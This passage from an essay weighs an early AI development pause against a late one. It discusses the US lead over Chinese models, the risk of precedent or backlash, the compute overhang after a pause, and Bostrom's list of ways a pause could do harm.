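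Some people think the US has already lost its lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote in a report on the Chinese model Kimi K3 that "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that the model was at least four months behind, and probably six, partly because it seemed better at benchmarks than at practical work. Kimi K3 came third in one widely used ranking in July but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

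Public tests probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are. In October, Artificial Analysis, the company behind that ranking, based 60% of its score on private questions or hidden answers for the first time and gave more weight to practical tasks. The best open model went from three points behind the leader to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

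The measured lag may also understate how long American companies could pause before rivals caught up. It compares released models, and companies such as Anthropic have stronger unreleased ones. Rivals also learn from American models. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from them, a practice called distillation. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, there would be less to extract, so a rival seven months behind might need more than seven months to catch up.

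A lead can grow as well as shrink. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap could widen to nine months, after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips in Asia to Chinese companies and American developers made distillation harder. The nine-month figure is a news outlet's estimate. But if such measures do add two months to the lead, they help a late pause as much as keeping two months of lead by not pausing today.

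Even a nine-month lead is too short for the one-year pause in the five-year example. A society that wants to pause for a full year near the threshold will need China's agreement, however carefully American companies have preserved their lead. The lead would then mainly be a fallback in case the talks failed.

### Precedent and backlash

Public support is harder to measure than months of lead, but Grace thinks a first pause would increase it. People hold back their support partly because a pause feels impossible, and seeing one happen would change that. A first pause would also leave mechanisms in place for the next one and give people practice before the most important pause.

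A reader answered with the example of Covid-19. The reader wasn't sure that the world was as well prepared for another pandemic as it had been in 2020, given the politics of the measures against Covid. Scientists had learned a lot, but opponents of the measures had had years to organise. Someone replied that lockdowns caused a backlash because they disrupted ordinary life, whereas almost nobody would notice a pause in AI research. Another reader pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that quickly developed and mass-produced Covid vaccines, as a model that the next response could improve on.

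The comparison with lockdowns is fair for a short pause. A long pause might be more noticeable because it could lower share prices, and many people would see the effect on their savings.

The reader who raised Covid also argued more generally that doing something once makes it easier to do again if people agree, both at the time and afterwards, that it was effective, fair and worth its downsides. An early pause might not meet that standard even if it worked. If nothing terrible happened, supporters could credit the pause and opponents could say there had never been any danger. But a second pause would concern much stronger AI, so people who thought the first was a waste of time might still support another, just as they would probably react differently to a virus visibly deadlier than Covid.

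One commenter thought an early pause was about as likely to raise the chance of a later pause as to lower it. The commenter worried most about a pause taken while the immediate risk was low. If one country paused alone, China could catch up, and powerful interest groups could argue, probably correctly, that the pause had done little to reduce the danger.

If an early pause is as likely to raise the chance of a late one by 20 percentage points as to lower it by 20, that uncertainty is no reason to wait, because the average effect is zero and the society still has the early year. A more pessimistic version assumes that precedent does no good and that an early pause has a 50% chance of causing a backlash that rules out a late one. If the late pause originally had a 33% chance, it now has about 16%. The expected loss is less than half an early year with R at 2.6, but more than one and a half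 with R at 10, which makes the early pause a mistake.

Recent events offer a little evidence that support for slowing AI survives setbacks. AI companies carried on after the 2023 open letter and no catastrophe followed, which could have discredited everyone who signed it, but by 2026 many of the companies' own employees were asking for a way to slow down. OpenAI's second halt to training in 2026 is weaker evidence that the first had set a precedent, because a new security failure prompted it.

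The usual examples from other technologies, the recombinant DNA moratorium and nuclear power, each involve a single period of restraint, so they provide little evidence about whether a first pause makes a second one easier.

### How much of the delay lasts

Developers may also make up the time they lose. Suppose AI progress stops for a year and then resumes at 1.5 times its old pace, because chips, money and ideas accumulated during the pause. Each year of faster progress recovers half a year, so two years after the pause ends, AI is where it would have been without it. The table shows how much of the delay from a one-year pause remains when AI reaches the threshold.

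| Progress still needed to reach the threshold when the halt begins | Delay that remains at the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| One year's worth | 8 months |
| Two years' worth | 4 months |
| Three years' worth or more | None |

In the five-year example, a pause now would then leave the date of the threshold unchanged. If the safety field's growth is calendar-driven, the pause adds no researcher-years. If growth is capability-driven, the field does about 210 fewer researcher-years of work than with no pause, because it spends an extra year at its smallest size and less time at its larger sizes. A pause at the threshold still adds the full 1,556 researcher-years.

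If catch-up is that fast, this is a strong argument for waiting. But a late pause can also create an overhang. The count of researcher-years ends at the threshold, so it leaves out what happens after the pause, when developers would resume with a year's worth of unused chips and ideas and make their fastest progress with the most dangerous systems.

Nobody has measured how fast AI would catch up after a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, developers would get 32% more computing power per dollar after a one-year pause that didn't restrict chip development, and 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Better algorithms could also let each chip do 2.8 times as much after a year, if the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months. With both gains, developers could do 3.7 times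 as much per dollar after a one-year pause. The true figure would probably be lower, since researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, and developers would have made some of these gains without a pause.

Cheaper computing also makes a later pause harder to enforce, because more people can afford a secret project. A 32% improvement wouldn't change much, but a 16-fold one might let many small groups afford dangerous training.

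The overhang can also consist of things people haven't realised AI can do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that without reinforcement learning from human feedback, people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to use it once they discovered their mistake. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes him as writing that avoiding the method would mean "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later".

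Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied that removing an overhang is hard to tell apart from discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. For a few years, only a small circle of people around the game *AI Dungeon* knew about the technique. When it became widely known, companies began training models to use it, and the models improved significantly. Conjecture thought that the years of obscurity had greatly slowed progress. It also objected that nobody can tell in advance which abilities are safe in which model, so each new ability adds a risk of catastrophe.

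Later progress gives some support to each side. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, took the same idea much further. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without this training. If reasoning models had arrived a year later and then improved at the same rate, the best score would now be eight points lower, or about seven months behind. More than half of the delay would then have lasted, as Conjecture would expect.

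But the pace more than doubled when companies adopted the method. If researchers made a discovery like that during a pause, AI could advance much faster after the pause than before it, even without extra chips, which is closer to Christiano's worry. The two sides disagree about whether waiting a year would have made progress after 2024 even faster, and the index can't show that.

Tom's Hardware reports that the tighter American rules on renting chips have already left data centres in Asia with spare chip capacity, while Z.ai has allegedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. If the United States relaxed the rules, Chinese companies could rent that capacity almost immediately. The rules have also given them a reason to find substitutes, and DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by Huawei.

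The size of an overhang therefore depends partly on what a pause restricts and what investors expect. A ban on large training runs alone lets companies keep building data centres, whereas limits on chip production leave them with less extra computing power to train with when the pause ends. If investors expect a long pause, they will probably fund fewer chip factories, but if a one-year halt came as a surprise, companies would still finish projects already under way.

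Governments could also lift the pause gradually. If they held AI progress to its old pace afterwards, AI would reach the threshold a full year later than it would have without the pause, however many chips had piled up. This would require a second agreement, or a first one that also covers the restart.

### When a pause goes badly

Bostrom's preference for a late pause comes with a warning about badly run ones. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The first is a pause that comes too early, so that people decide it was pointless and become less willing to pause when it would help. Others include:

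- New rules produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work.
- An exemption for national security moves AI research from civilian companies to the military, with less openness and perhaps worse alignment work.
- Countries accuse each other of cheating, and a dispute over the agreement becomes a conflict.
- The economy goes into recession, and people fight harder over what is left.
- AI companies close ranks against the campaign, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

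Bostrom gives no probabilities, so we can't use the list to judge whether a pause is a good idea. Most of the items apply to a late pause as much as to an early one, and some probably apply more. If an army is the only group exempt from the pause, it gains more when AI is nearly at the threshold, and so does a country that cheats. Bostrom also mentions that a failed campaign for a pause could have benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who see that research as an acceptable alternative to pausing.

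He then compares pauses by who imposes them and finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very clear, the competitor might even agree to stop too.

A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more of the listed dangers. Bostrom thinks it is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. This complicates Grace's argument, because the public anger that would make a second pause easier to win could also make the first one harder to end.

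An international ban with good inspections could avoid some of the military dangers, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development would have to stop in every country. Bostrom is more hopeful about limited agreements. If American and Chinese developers were about level just before dangerous systems arrived, both governments could pause without either needing a lead, by suspending large training runs for a fixed period and letting inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

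He also describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. People give much more weight to imminent costs than to distant ones, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date for advanced AI arrived, the people in charge could decide to wait a little longer. Competition would probably prevent this if several developers were free to go ahead. The risk is more serious when one dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion controls the date.
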